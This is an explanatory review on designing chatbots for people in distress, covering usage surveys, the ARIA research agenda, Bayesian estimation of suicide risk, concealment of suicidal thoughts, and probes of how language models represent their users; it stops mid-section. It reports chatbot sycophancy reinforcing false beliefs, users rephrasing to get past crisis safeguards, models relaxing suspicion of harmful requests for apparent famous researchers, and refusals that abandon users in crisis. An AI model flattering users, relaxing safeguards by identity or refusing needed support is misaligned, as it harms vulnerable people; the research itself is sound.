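# Designing AI for people in distress: what a system must model about its user and about its own effects

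## Why is a person in distress a hard test for AI?

Computer scientists, clinical psychologists and psychiatrists all study how to design AI systems for people in distress. They study what a chatbot, a conversational program built on a large language model, would have to represent about its user and the effects of its own replies before anyone could rely on it to help a person who is anxious, depressed or in crisis. By some industry estimates, there are more than 100 chatbots made for mental health, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*. General-purpose chatbots matter at least as much, because people bring their troubles to whatever program they already use. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, interviewed in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), describes "relational drift", in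 which someone starts with emails and work tasks and the conversation slides into private matters.

A large language model generates a reply one word or word fragment at a time. It computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next, and the program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers train the model first on a vast collection of human writing and then on examples and ratings of good replies, which shift its output towards answers that people like. The model works from the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and, in some products, notes from earlier conversations. It usually has no other information about the person. In July 2025 Brown University described how such models generate text as statistical inference and said they have little intuition about the inner states of the people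 they talk to, a claim that other researchers dispute.

### Who turns to chatbots for support

One in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. That is roughly one chatbot user in five, since 49 per cent of adults now use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Searching for information is far more common (42 per cent), and 4 per cent of adults use chatbots for companionship.

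Other surveys give higher figures, largely because they ask a broader question or ask younger people. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share at 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet, but it counts any significant emotional or social interaction with a chatbot. A third of that group considered the chatbot a friend. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026), which summarises a paper of 30 November in *JAMA Network Open*, reports that 34 per cent of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 had turned to a chatbot for mental health support at least once, and 27 per cent within the past month. Gotkine's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026) puts the share among adolescents at almost one in five. Mills Rodrigo cites a panel of over 1,000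 people aged 13 to 21 in which the share was 13.1 per cent overall and 22.2 per cent among those aged 18 and over.

These surveys cannot show whether the chatbots did their users any good. HealthDay reports that young adults who had sought support from a chatbot in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. Perhaps depressed people seek out chatbots, perhaps chatbots make some people worse, or perhaps something else, such as the cost of a therapist, drives both. Settling the matter would require knowing the causal effect, which is the difference between what happened to a person after a reply or a system and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to any one person without it. Opinions are a poor substitute, because clinicians mostly see the people for whom something has gone wrong,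 and contented users may not notice a slow change in themselves. When Pew Research Center asked about happiness, 8 per cent of adults said chatbots helped theirs, 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it and 36 per cent said neither. Of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists whom the British Psychological Society surveyed, about 76 per cent thought the technology was harming their clients' well-being, according to Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă privind sfaturile despre sănătatea mintală oferite de inteligența artificială*.

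### The agenda of the ARIA institute

When Brown University announced its new AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA) in July 2025, Brown computer scientist Ellie Pavlick set out three requirements for any system that talks to people who may be in distress. It needs a strong understanding of the person. It needs "a deep causal understanding of the world", including how its own behaviour affects that world. And it should be transparent about why it makes its recommendations, so that users have grounds to trust it. Pavlick started with mental health because she thinks it contains all the hardest problems facing AI. She told The Brown Daily Herald, in *Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute*, that "current AI can't handle" these problems.

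The US National Science Foundation is funding ARIA with $20 million, one of five such grants it announced together. The grant runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2030, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health at Dartmouth College. Pavlick leads the project with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The research team comes from Brown, Dartmouth, Colby College, New York University, Carnegie Mellon, the University of California at Berkeley and at San Diego, the University of New Mexico, the Santa Fe Institute and the non-profit Data and Society. Other collaborators include Google and the National Institutes of Health. Michael Frank, who directs Brown's Center for Computational Brain Science, told The Brown Daily Herald that the project aims to assist human therapists, not replace them.

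The grant divides the research into three pillars.

- Grounding covers learning methods that yield rich causal models, and ways to measure progress towards trustworthy assistants. The word comes from philosophy and linguistics, where, as Brown Alumni Magazine explains, it concerns whether the meaning of words depends on a connection to the physical world, the senses or social life. In one of Pavlick's own studies the text-trained model GPT-3 saw a few examples of "left" in a simple grid and then worked out "right".
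- Instructability is a less obvious name. Under it fall theories of how people interact with AI, ways of establishing trust, and methods for describing what goes on inside a model.
- Alignment means, in this grant, defining precisely what it is for a system to serve human values and finding measures for it, with human-centred design as the starting point.

Brown University (2025) reports that researchers at the launch meeting in November 2025 discussed interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output), adapting to different users, involving patients and others in the design, and a trustworthiness rating like those in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. A year later ARIA listed four themes. "Beyond Chatbots" concerns systems that learn world models, which are internal models of how situations work and develop. "Crash Test Dummies" are realistic simulators of human behaviour on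 which developers could test a system before real people use it. "Artificial Third" deals with how norms and trust emerge and change over the course of a person's dealings with an AI. "Safe and Healthy Society" covers work with patients, clinicians, policy makers and civil society groups. Interpretability is no longer a separate theme, which is a little surprising because transparency was one of Pavlick's three requirements. The institute's home page listed no publications in November 2026, which is no failing for a grant barely a year old, but it means that for now ARIA offers a research agenda and any findings have to come from other sources.

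Pavlick said that being able to build a system does not mean it should exist, since "not all of them will have a net benefit", and that the institute would also ask which systems to leave unbuilt. That is an unusual question for an institute with money to build things. To answer it, researchers would again need to know a system's causal effect, which is the difference between how people fare with it and how the same people would have fared without it. The commitment to ask this question is also in tension with the rest of the grant, which pays for the development of assistants. Dartmouth News' *Dartmouth Joins New National Center on AI and Mental Health* (2025) reports that ARIA researchers at Dartmouth are to put AI into devices and wearable sensors that offer users personalised assessment and intervention.

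### Other groups at work

While ARIA wants to build better systems, the AI Psychological Research Coalition wants to find out how current ones affect people. The psychologist Zak Stein founded it, and Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced its launch in February 2026, when its name still included "Harms". Its first conference was held at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post based on the coalition's own releases. The participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research: mental illness and crises, cognitive functioning, social functioning, inner processes such as emotion regulation, dependency, people's relationship to information, and child development. Mitch Prinstein, one of the conveners, said in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee,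 2026) that more than half of some 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state already used chatbots, and that two to four in every classroom would rather interact with one than with another child.

Campaigners and researchers founded the coalition, which describes its literature review as an effort "to bridge research and advocacy". Its urgency therefore deserves some caution, but groups less involved in campaigning have reached similar conclusions about priorities. A World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended that governments and industry treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and that their responses cover all generative systems, whatever their purpose. In July a position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* called for comparative trials and standardised safety tests. *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz,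 2026) cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Transluce, an independent laboratory. Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford study the chat logs of people who became delusional.

No one yet knows how often chatbots do harm. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in *npj Digital Medicine* that started from 3,137 papers, kept 119 and catalogued 22 types of harm. According to the review, it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

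### What makes the setting hard

Helping a person in distress is harder for a chatbot than writing computer code, because the conditions that make coding easier can all fail. A user who wants code describes the task and has little reason to misstate it. A test shows within seconds whether the program runs. A user who is pleased with working code is usually right to be pleased, and code that works for one person works for the next.

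The person's condition is a hidden state that the system must infer from what they write. It includes their psychological state, which can change within hours, and their traits, which stay fairly stable. For example, two users might write at two in the morning that they cannot see the point of going to work tomorrow. One has had a bad week and will feel better after some sleep. The other has a long-standing vulnerability to depression and is sliding into another episode. Their words are identical, and their psychological states that night may be nearly so, but they need different responses. A therapist could also draw on the person's face, voice and history. Pavlick has suggested that smartwatches might one day supply behavioural and biometric data, though she acknowledges that this raises questions of privacy and accuracy.

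People also conceal things from some listeners and not others. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of people who had recently used AI for health information said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and Prinstein's pupils used chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents or teachers. A chatbot may therefore be told things that no person is told. But people also have reasons to hold back from a chatbot. Many chatbots respond to alarming statements with a refusal or a crisis line number, and Leibowicz and Saltz note that users can learn to get around such safeguards by rephrasing. Someone who wants the conversation to continue may stop using the words that trigger these responses, and the absence of those words is then weak evidence that the person is safe.

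Harm and benefit can take weeks to appear, so a good reply does not guarantee a good trajectory, the course of a person's condition over many exchanges. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: chatting with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, texting with an unfamiliar fellow student, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling. On day 15, however, only those who had texted another student reported lower loneliness, and the chatbot had done no better than the journal. Measuring only mood after each chat would have made Sam look like a success. Because the assignment was random,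 the journal group gives a fair estimate of how the chatbot's users would have fared with a minimal activity. The researchers caution against reading too much into the result. They found no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, and students have company within reach that a housebound older person may lack.

The user's approval is also an unreliable guide, because people often like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry contrasts it with a friend who tells you to get out of bed, or that you were wrong and should apologise. She argues that nobody enjoys hearing this, but people grow from it. Sparks (2026), in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That’s Bad for Students*, reports on an experimental study in *Science* by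 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, who found that flattering chatbots left adults surer that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship after a disagreement. Those adults were not selected for being in distress, but the problem seems likely to be worse for someone whose distress consists partly of a false belief, such as the conviction that friends have turned against them, because agreement reinforces the belief.

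A reply that helps one person can hurt another. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to remind users that they are not talking to a human, and New York and California have asked companies for such reminders. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Kokal (2026) interviews the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius, who thinks these reminders could deepen the isolation of some of the people they are meant to protect. She says that most users already know the chatbot is a machine, and that in her research on Replika, a chatbot made for relationships, some users described feeling suicidal after it behaved in ways that broke the illusion. Her argument comes from an opinion piece based on users' own accounts, and no trial has yet confirmed it. Leibowicz and Saltz argue that refusals carry a similar risk, because a chatbot that declines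 to discuss mental health may abandon a user in a crisis, and some people have no other support.

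## What would a system need to know about the person it is talking to?

The same words from two users can call for different replies, so a system needs a user model. A user model is whatever the system represents about the person it is talking to, either in written notes or in its internal activity while it computes a reply.

### The contents of a user model

The person's current state affects the tone and order of a reply even when the information stays the same. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, imagine a student who emails a professor for guidance, once in a panic and once full of ideas. A good professor reassures the student before explaining anything in the first case, and goes straight to the problem in the second.

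Traits and history help the system interpret a person's current state. A user who slept three hours and feels wonderful may simply have enjoyed a party. But if the user has bipolar disorder, little sleep and high spirits can be early signs of mania, and a chatbot that shares the excitement and helps plan an expensive purchase is making a mistake.

The system also needs to know what the user believes. Agreeing with a false belief can reinforce it, so when a user describes their colleagues as hostile, the system has to allow that the user may be mistaken. It must also consider the user's beliefs about the system itself, because someone who expects it to alert the police will choose their words accordingly.

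A system needs to model risk, the chance of serious harm, separately from distress, because risk does not follow directly from how upset someone sounds. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 29 studies that followed people for about nine years on average. Of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts, 1.7 per cent died by suicide.

The user's goals determine whether even a sensible reply is welcome. Someone who wants to be heard may take a list of breathing exercises as a brush-off, while someone who wants help with a resignation letter may find questions about their feelings intrusive. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Overall, they ranked honesty above warmth, and the more acute their problems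 were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate in a crisis. This suggests that the people most at risk will be the least pleased by escalation. It doesn't prove that escalation is wrong, since people in a crisis may not want what would keep them safe.

Finally, the system needs to know something about the people around the user. Most of the respondents in that survey were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. This complicates referral to human help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or someone they trust. "Talk to a friend" is good advice for many people, but someone who believes their friends would be better off without them may be unable to follow it. It is dangerous for the system to suggest talking to a partner the user is afraid of.

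### Inference about a hidden state

Bayes' rule describes how far a message should change the system's estimate of a hidden state:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) ÷ P(message)

P(state), the prior, is the probability of a state before the message arrives. P(message | state), the likelihood, is the probability that a person in that state would write those words. P(message) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all possible states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

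Suppose a user writes "I can't do this any more" late one evening. The system allows for only three states and starts with the probabilities in the second column below. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| State of the user | Before | Likelihood of "I can't do this any more" | After the message | Likelihood of "I mean my job" | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired of a task | 90% | 0.01 | 55% | 0.9 | 66% |
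| Low mood | 9% | 0.05 | 27% | 0.6 | 22% |
| Suicidal | 1% | 0.3 | 18% | 0.5 | 12% |

Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.009, 0.0045 and 0.003, which add up to 0.0165. The suicidal state's share is 0.003, or about 18 per cent of the total. Being tired of a task is still the most likely explanation, but a risk of nearly one in five justifies asking, so the system asks what the user means. The user says they mean the job.

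That answer lowers the probability that the person is suicidal only to about 12 per cent. The likelihood in the last row is 0.5 because half of the suicidal people in this example would hide what they are thinking and also say that they meant the job. If only one in twenty would do so, the same answer would lower the probability to about 1.4 per cent. How much an answer should reassure the system therefore depends on how often people in danger would give it.

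The result also depends on the base rate, or how common a condition is among a system's users. If 0.1 per cent of users were suicidal rather than 1 per cent, and the other 0.9 per cent had low mood instead, the first message would raise the probability that the user is suicidal to about 2 per cent. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. That estimate leaves out people who keep such thoughts to themselves.

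A language model does not work through a table like this one when it writes a reply. A developer who built the calculation into a product would still need to know what people in each state write, and that information is hard to collect from people who are hiding their state.

### How often people conceal suicidal thoughts

Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, combined 94 studies with more than a million participants. One of the researchers summarises the results in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*. Fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviours had told anyone. Among those who had them in the past month, 38 per cent had. For close to 60 per cent of people who died by suicide, there was no record that they had told anyone.

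Other surveys find more openness. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 75.6 per cent of 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had disclosed them. The rate may be higher partly because the survey covered a whole lifetime, which gives people many chances to tell someone. Surveys also miss people who hide their suicidal thoughts from researchers. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports that 48 per cent had told nobody, and that people with few social contacts were more likely to stay silent. Some of these people may well be talking to chatbots.

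The best evidence on concealment from a monitoring system comes from *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025). For 30 days, the researchers sent three short surveys a day to the phones of adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. If someone rated an active suicidal thought at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to reach them within 12 hours, usually by phone. Of the 81 participants who later recalled having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey, 59 per cent said they had hidden or understated them at least once. The most common reason for considering this was not wanting the researchers to contact them. About half also feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation. The researchers had explained the procedure in detail beforehand, and none of the 78 check-ins they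 completed led to a police visit or a hospital admission.

The study shows that a safety procedure can reduce the information it depends on. If chatbot users avoid the words that bring up a crisis line number, the chatbot's user model may show an improvement that has not happened. These results do not support the figure of 0.5 in the invented example, because participants received about 90 surveys each, and hiding something once in 90 surveys is very different from hiding it half the time.

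People are similarly careful with clinicians. According to *When the clinician becomes the manager*, 70 per cent of therapy clients who concealed suicidal thoughts in an earlier study feared the practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. Others disclose only part of the truth, like a participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, who told her therapist about the thoughts but not her intent or plan. Some therapists try to prevent this by explaining early on what would and would not lead to a hospital stay, as clinicians with military clients describe in *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*. A chatbot could do the same. The young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a study meant to inform automated safety-planning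 tools, held back partly because they did not know the rules.

People who deny having had suicidal thoughts may have forgotten them rather than concealed them. In *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, Shin, Gratch and Cha (2025) asked adolescents about suicidal thoughts five times a day for two weeks. Of the 48 who reported such thoughts at the time, 35 per cent denied them in an interview afterwards and about 41 per cent denied them in a written survey. Those who denied them tended to have had milder and less frequent thoughts, which suggests that some had forgotten them. A chatbot therefore learns different things from asking "How are you right now?" and "How have you been lately?", and a denial in response to the second is weaker evidence of how the person felt on any particular evening.

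The work of McHugh and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much reassurance to take when someone expresses no suicidal thoughts. Across 71 studies, 41 per cent of people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment, while 86 per cent of the others had expressed none. Those who later died by suicide were therefore about 0.69 times (0.59 ÷ 0.86) as likely as the others to have expressed none. By this rough calculation, an assessment in which someone expresses no suicidal thoughts lowers the estimated odds of a later suicide by about a third, much as the answer about the job did in the invented example. Outside psychiatric settings, where only 22 per cent of those who died had expressed such thoughts, it lowers them by about a fifth. Not everyone who died without having expressed suicidal thoughts was hiding them, because such thoughts can begin after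 an assessment.

### How much of a person changes from one occasion to the next

If people mostly stayed the same, a system could build its user model once and keep it. Harry and colleagues tried to measure how much people change. They took 5,001 Reddit posts written by 1,667 users between 2006 and 2016, three per user, from three different forums. Two programs extracted psychological features from each post, one by matching its words against lists of emotional and social words, the other by having the language model GPT-4o look for patterns. GPT-4o then completed standard questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

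Their analysis treats each score as the sum of a trait, a state and measurement error. The share of variance that lies between persons is then:

Var(trait) ÷ [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)]

Differences between people accounted for 26 per cent of the variation with the word lists and 28 per cent with GPT-4o's patterns. The remaining 72 to 74 per cent was variation among posts by the same person.

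The within-person figure includes measurement error, which may be large, so it does not show that people are "three-quarters state". When the researchers compared the two methods scale by scale, the scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues point out that the overall shape of a post's profile agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.71, but such agreement can arise when nearly everyone scores higher on some scales than on others.

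Another problem, which Harry and colleagues acknowledge, is that having only three posts per user inflates the between-person share. Even if users did not differ at all and every score were random, the average of three posts would vary from user to user, with a third of the variance of a single post. Without a correction, the calculation would then attribute (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 25 per cent, of the variance to differences between persons. The shares they report for individual scales run from 25 to 31 per cent. They argue that pure noise would have produced less uniform results across 26 scales, but a 25 per cent floor would make the results uniform.

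The scores did carry some information. With both methods, posts in forums about suicide and depression scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum, as the researchers had predicted. They also cite earlier work by the psychologist William Fleeson, in which differences between people typically accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in personality as expressed in behaviour. It is therefore plausible that people vary a great deal from one occasion to the next, although the Reddit data are weak evidence for the exact figure. Suicidal thoughts in particular can rise and fall within a few hours, as Shin and colleagues note, so a system that relies on yesterday's estimate may be wrong.

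### Symptoms that cause one another

Even a current list of symptoms leaves out how they affect each other. In the traditional view, a disorder such as depression is an underlying condition that produces poor sleep, fatigue and low mood, as an infection produces fever and a cough. In psychological network theory, which Angélique Cramer, Denny Borsboom and others developed, symptoms cause one another, and there need not be a single underlying cause. Poor sleep leads to fatigue, fatigue to missed work, missed work to worry, and worry to another night of poor sleep. A loop like this can continue after the event that started it has passed.

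Researchers draw such a network as a graph, with factors as nodes and causes as arrows. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) uses these graphs to build simulated patients, with nodes for behaviours, emotions, thoughts, bodily sensations and outside events. In one example, anxiety leads a patient to avoid talking about personal struggles. This deepens the patient's isolation, which increases the anxiety. The patient may start to talk about these struggles as trust grows.

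The right reply can depend on which problem is causing which, even when the symptoms are the same. Suppose two users both sleep badly and feel low. One lies awake worrying about debt, and exhaustion lowers his mood the next day. The other feels too low to get up, dozes through the afternoon and then cannot sleep at night. A fixed time for getting up could help the second user a good deal, but the first would gain more from a plan for the debt.

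Drawing the correct arrows is much harder than listing symptoms. Ten factors allow 90 possible arrows, and a conversation may provide evidence for only a few of them. Users cannot always fill in the rest because, as Li and colleagues recognise, they may not notice some links or may not report them. Knowing that two symptoms appear together does not help much, because either could cause the other or a third factor could cause both. When Li and colleagues trained a model to draw the graphs, another language model judged whether each link was plausible, but a plausible link may still be wrong for a particular patient. A system would need to follow the person over time, or see what happens when one factor changes, to find out whether the link is right. Until then, it should treat the arrow as a guess that it can check with the user.

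### The relationship and its history

The user model so far describes a person as if the chatbot were only an observer. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that this is too narrow. They adapt psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's account of child development, which places the child within widening circles of family, school and society. At the centre they put the relationship between the user and the chatbot, including what each has learned from the other. Around it they place the immediate use (tool or companion, text or voice), the connections between home, work and other settings, company decisions such as prices and model updates, and the wider culture's attitudes to AI. They also add a layer for time, meaning the history of this one relationship.

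In the main example, a chatbot gently questions a user's plan. Person A is young, uses the chatbot for research and has had 800 exchanges with it. Person B is older and lonely, has read alarming reports about AI and has had 80 exchanges with a companion chatbot. A takes the objection as a useful reality check and trusts the chatbot more, while B takes it as a cold rejection and withdraws. Their personalities explain only part of the difference. B might have accepted the same objection after several hundred more exchanges, or from a program that did not present itself as a companion.

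A user's history with a chatbot also affects what their words mean. Fabes and colleagues describe how users learn which phrasings get useful replies, while a chatbot with memory adapts to what they accept, ignore or rephrase. After 500 exchanges, both are responding to habits they have formed together. A message that would be alarming from a new user may be this user's usual way of opening a conversation. If a regular user is suddenly upset, the cause may also lie outside the conversation, such as the company replacing the model overnight.

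Fabes and colleagues present a conceptual framework and no new data. The framework lists dozens of influences without ranking them or predicting their size, so it is compatible with almost any user reaction. It is more useful as a checklist for building a user model, which would record what role the chatbot plays for this person, how long the two have been talking, and what has recently changed. A questionnaire about the user alone would miss this information.

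### Longer memory and wearable sensors

Longer memory would help a system most with judging a user's traits. If, despite the doubts above, 27 per cent of the variance in a single message reflects stable differences between people, that share rises to about 79 per cent in an average over ten separate occasions, because temporary ups and downs partly cancel out. Memory helps much less with judging the user's state on a given night, although a record of how someone usually writes makes it easier to notice when that night is different.

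Storing notes about a user also has considerable drawbacks. A wrong note can influence replies for months. If a chatbot recorded in March that a user was suicidal, it may treat an ordinary complaint in October as an emergency, or mistake a physical illness for depression. A record of someone's worst nights can leak, and a court can demand it. Fabes and colleagues count the collection, retention and use of data among the influences that companies control and users rarely see. Users who know about the record may say less, as Knorr and Ammerman's participants did when they expected a phone call. A system could reduce these risks by letting users read, correct and delete what it stores, and by giving notes about passing states an early expiry date.

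Wearable sensors appeal to researchers because they do not depend on what a person chooses to say. As part of ARIA, Dartmouth planned to spend the first year looking for rapid shifts in physiology, behaviour and thinking that come before serious symptoms in people with major depression. The second year would focus on substance use, particularly opioids, and aim to step in before a relapse. The Dartmouth researchers can build on their earlier tools. StudentLife used a phone app to follow students' mental health over four years, MoodCapture looks for the onset of depression in images from a phone's front camera, and MindScape combines behavioural data with ChatGPT.

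A sensor's usefulness depends on how specific its signal is. When the invented user said that they meant the job, the estimated probability that they were suicidal was left at 12 per cent. Their watch now records three hours of sleep. If such short nights occur in 10 per cent of people who are tired of a task, 30 per cent of those in low mood and 40 per cent of suicidal people, the probability rises to about 27 per cent. But people who are sick of their jobs often sleep badly too. If the rates are instead 30, 35 and 40 per cent, the probability rises only to about 15 per cent. Both results assume that sleep and words provide independent evidence within each state, and that the watch measured sleep correctly. The watch may record a person who lies still and reads as asleep, and it collects no data when they take it off.

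Dartmouth describes MoodCapture as reliable but gives no error rates for any of these tools in its account of the plans. Andrew Campbell, who leads ARIA's mental health testbed, says the science of such assistants "is in its infancy". The privacy risks are easier to foresee. A camera or a watch collects information all day, including on the many days when nothing is wrong, and a user who agreed to share sleep data may not realise what else it reveals about their nights. Such monitoring may be worth the loss of privacy for someone who has had several severe depressive episodes and wants an early warning to share with their clinician. It is much harder to justify for everyone who uses a general-purpose chatbot, especially where the system could learn as much by asking one more question.

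## How good a picture of the user do present models form?

Researchers have found that large language models encode a good deal about the world, so Brown University's claim, when it announced ARIA, that they lack a mental model of the world is too strong. Brown's claim that they have little intuition about users' inner states is harder to settle. Researchers have studied what models encode about their users and how models answer test questions about people, but they have rarely compared a model's picture of a user with how that user felt.

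### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers. To build one for sadness, researchers would collect conversations labelled as sad or not sad, run the model on each, and record the activations h at one layer. They would then look for weights w and a constant b that make

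P(sad) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

high for the sad conversations and low for the others. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results. Finally, the researchers would test the probe on new conversations. The model itself stays the same throughout.

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. If every sad user writes "I am sad", a program that counts words will score just as well. And even if the model encodes the user's sadness, that information may not influence the reply.

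Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tackles the first problem by working out a floor for each probe, which is the score that a simple program reaches from the surface of the text. The useful quantity is how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input, and Garg sets it at 1 for published probes of language models. For example, researchers trained a probe to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probe was right 97 per cent of the time, while predictions based on word patterns from the number statements were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The probe therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent, of the possible improvement over word patterns.

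Some other well-known findings also hold up. Probes for the coordinates of places around the world achieved 63 to 77 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline, and a probe for the board position in a model trained on the game Othello achieved 92 per cent. But probes for locations within New York City did no better than a program that used the letters and numbers in the place names. The positive results and Pavlick's own finding that GPT-3 could work out "right" from examples of "left" are hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no mental model of the world. However, a model's representation of a map or a game board is much easier to check than its representation of a person's mood.

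### From the dashboard to editable user models

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show people a chatbot's model of them while they talked to it (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*). The probes estimated each user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. A user study suggested that seeing these estimates changed people's attitudes to the chatbot and revealed its unreliability and biases. Several participants also raised questions about privacy.

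The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but Garg found that word counts alone reached 92 to 98 per cent, so the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model had a picture of its user. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute in question, which left almost no room for a probe to outperform word counts.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoided this problem by using about 58,000 existing texts, roughly half of them real conversations with chatbots and the rest adversarial prompts. They asked three open models with seven or eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 attributes. One was the user's apparent emotional state, with the options neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. The researchers ran two copies of each model.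 The first copy read the conversation, and a trained filter compressed its activations into 128 numbers. The second copy received only those numbers, without the conversation, and had to give the same answers.

Probes could read the user's attributes from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the full activations, which are 32 times as long. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the numbers towards a different value for an attribute changed 78 per cent of the model's answers about that attribute, compared with 21 per cent for a similar change to the full activations and 13 per cent for a random change. These edits were far from precise, because they also changed an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the other attributes.

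Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on artificial introductions that stated or strongly hinted at an attribute. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar introductions but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations. This is the most useful result for people in distress, because it suggests that a detector trained on sentences such as "I feel hopeless" may do badly with a user who writes about unpaid bills and never names a feeling.

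When the researchers averaged the representations of all users, each model's average corresponded to a calm, middle-income European man with good intentions, although the models were confident only about the intentions. A calm default is reasonable when most users are calm, but it means that a person in distress may have to give the model a fair amount of evidence before it represents them as distressed.

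All of these scores measure agreement with the model's own answers, so they cannot show whether the model was right about anyone. The answers may also miss some of what the model encodes. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, language models that describe another model's activations in words. They found that the decoders revealed a model's assumptions about its user better than direct questions did, and predicted how the model's behaviour would change when the researchers altered its internal activity. Choi and colleagues warn that a model could infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears, in which case a correct inference would make matters worse.

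Even with better training data, probes still have their second weakness, which is that the model may not use the information they read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026, title shortened) compares reading a concept from a direction in a model's activations with pushing the model along that direction to change its output. The directions that gave the best reading of truthfulness and sentiment were not the ones that changed the output most. An accurate display of a user's mood could therefore miss the part of the model's activity that shapes the reply.

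Information about the user affects the replies of the most capable models in at least some cases. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and report lower confidence about their own behaviour, when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher. The effects varied between models and between researchers. Recognising a famous name is also much easier than noticing that a stranger is exhausted.

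### Do replies adapt to the user's state?

If most of the variation in what people express comes from the occasion, as Harry and colleagues estimate, a chatbot's replies should vary with the occasion too. In January 2026 they reported that language models are "state-blind". They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 77 opinion-survey questions and 50 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend. Each model answered every question seven times, once without a profile and once with each of six psychological profiles, for a total of 2,667 answers across the three models. One profile described an anxious person with little confidence, and another an ambitious person who prefers action.

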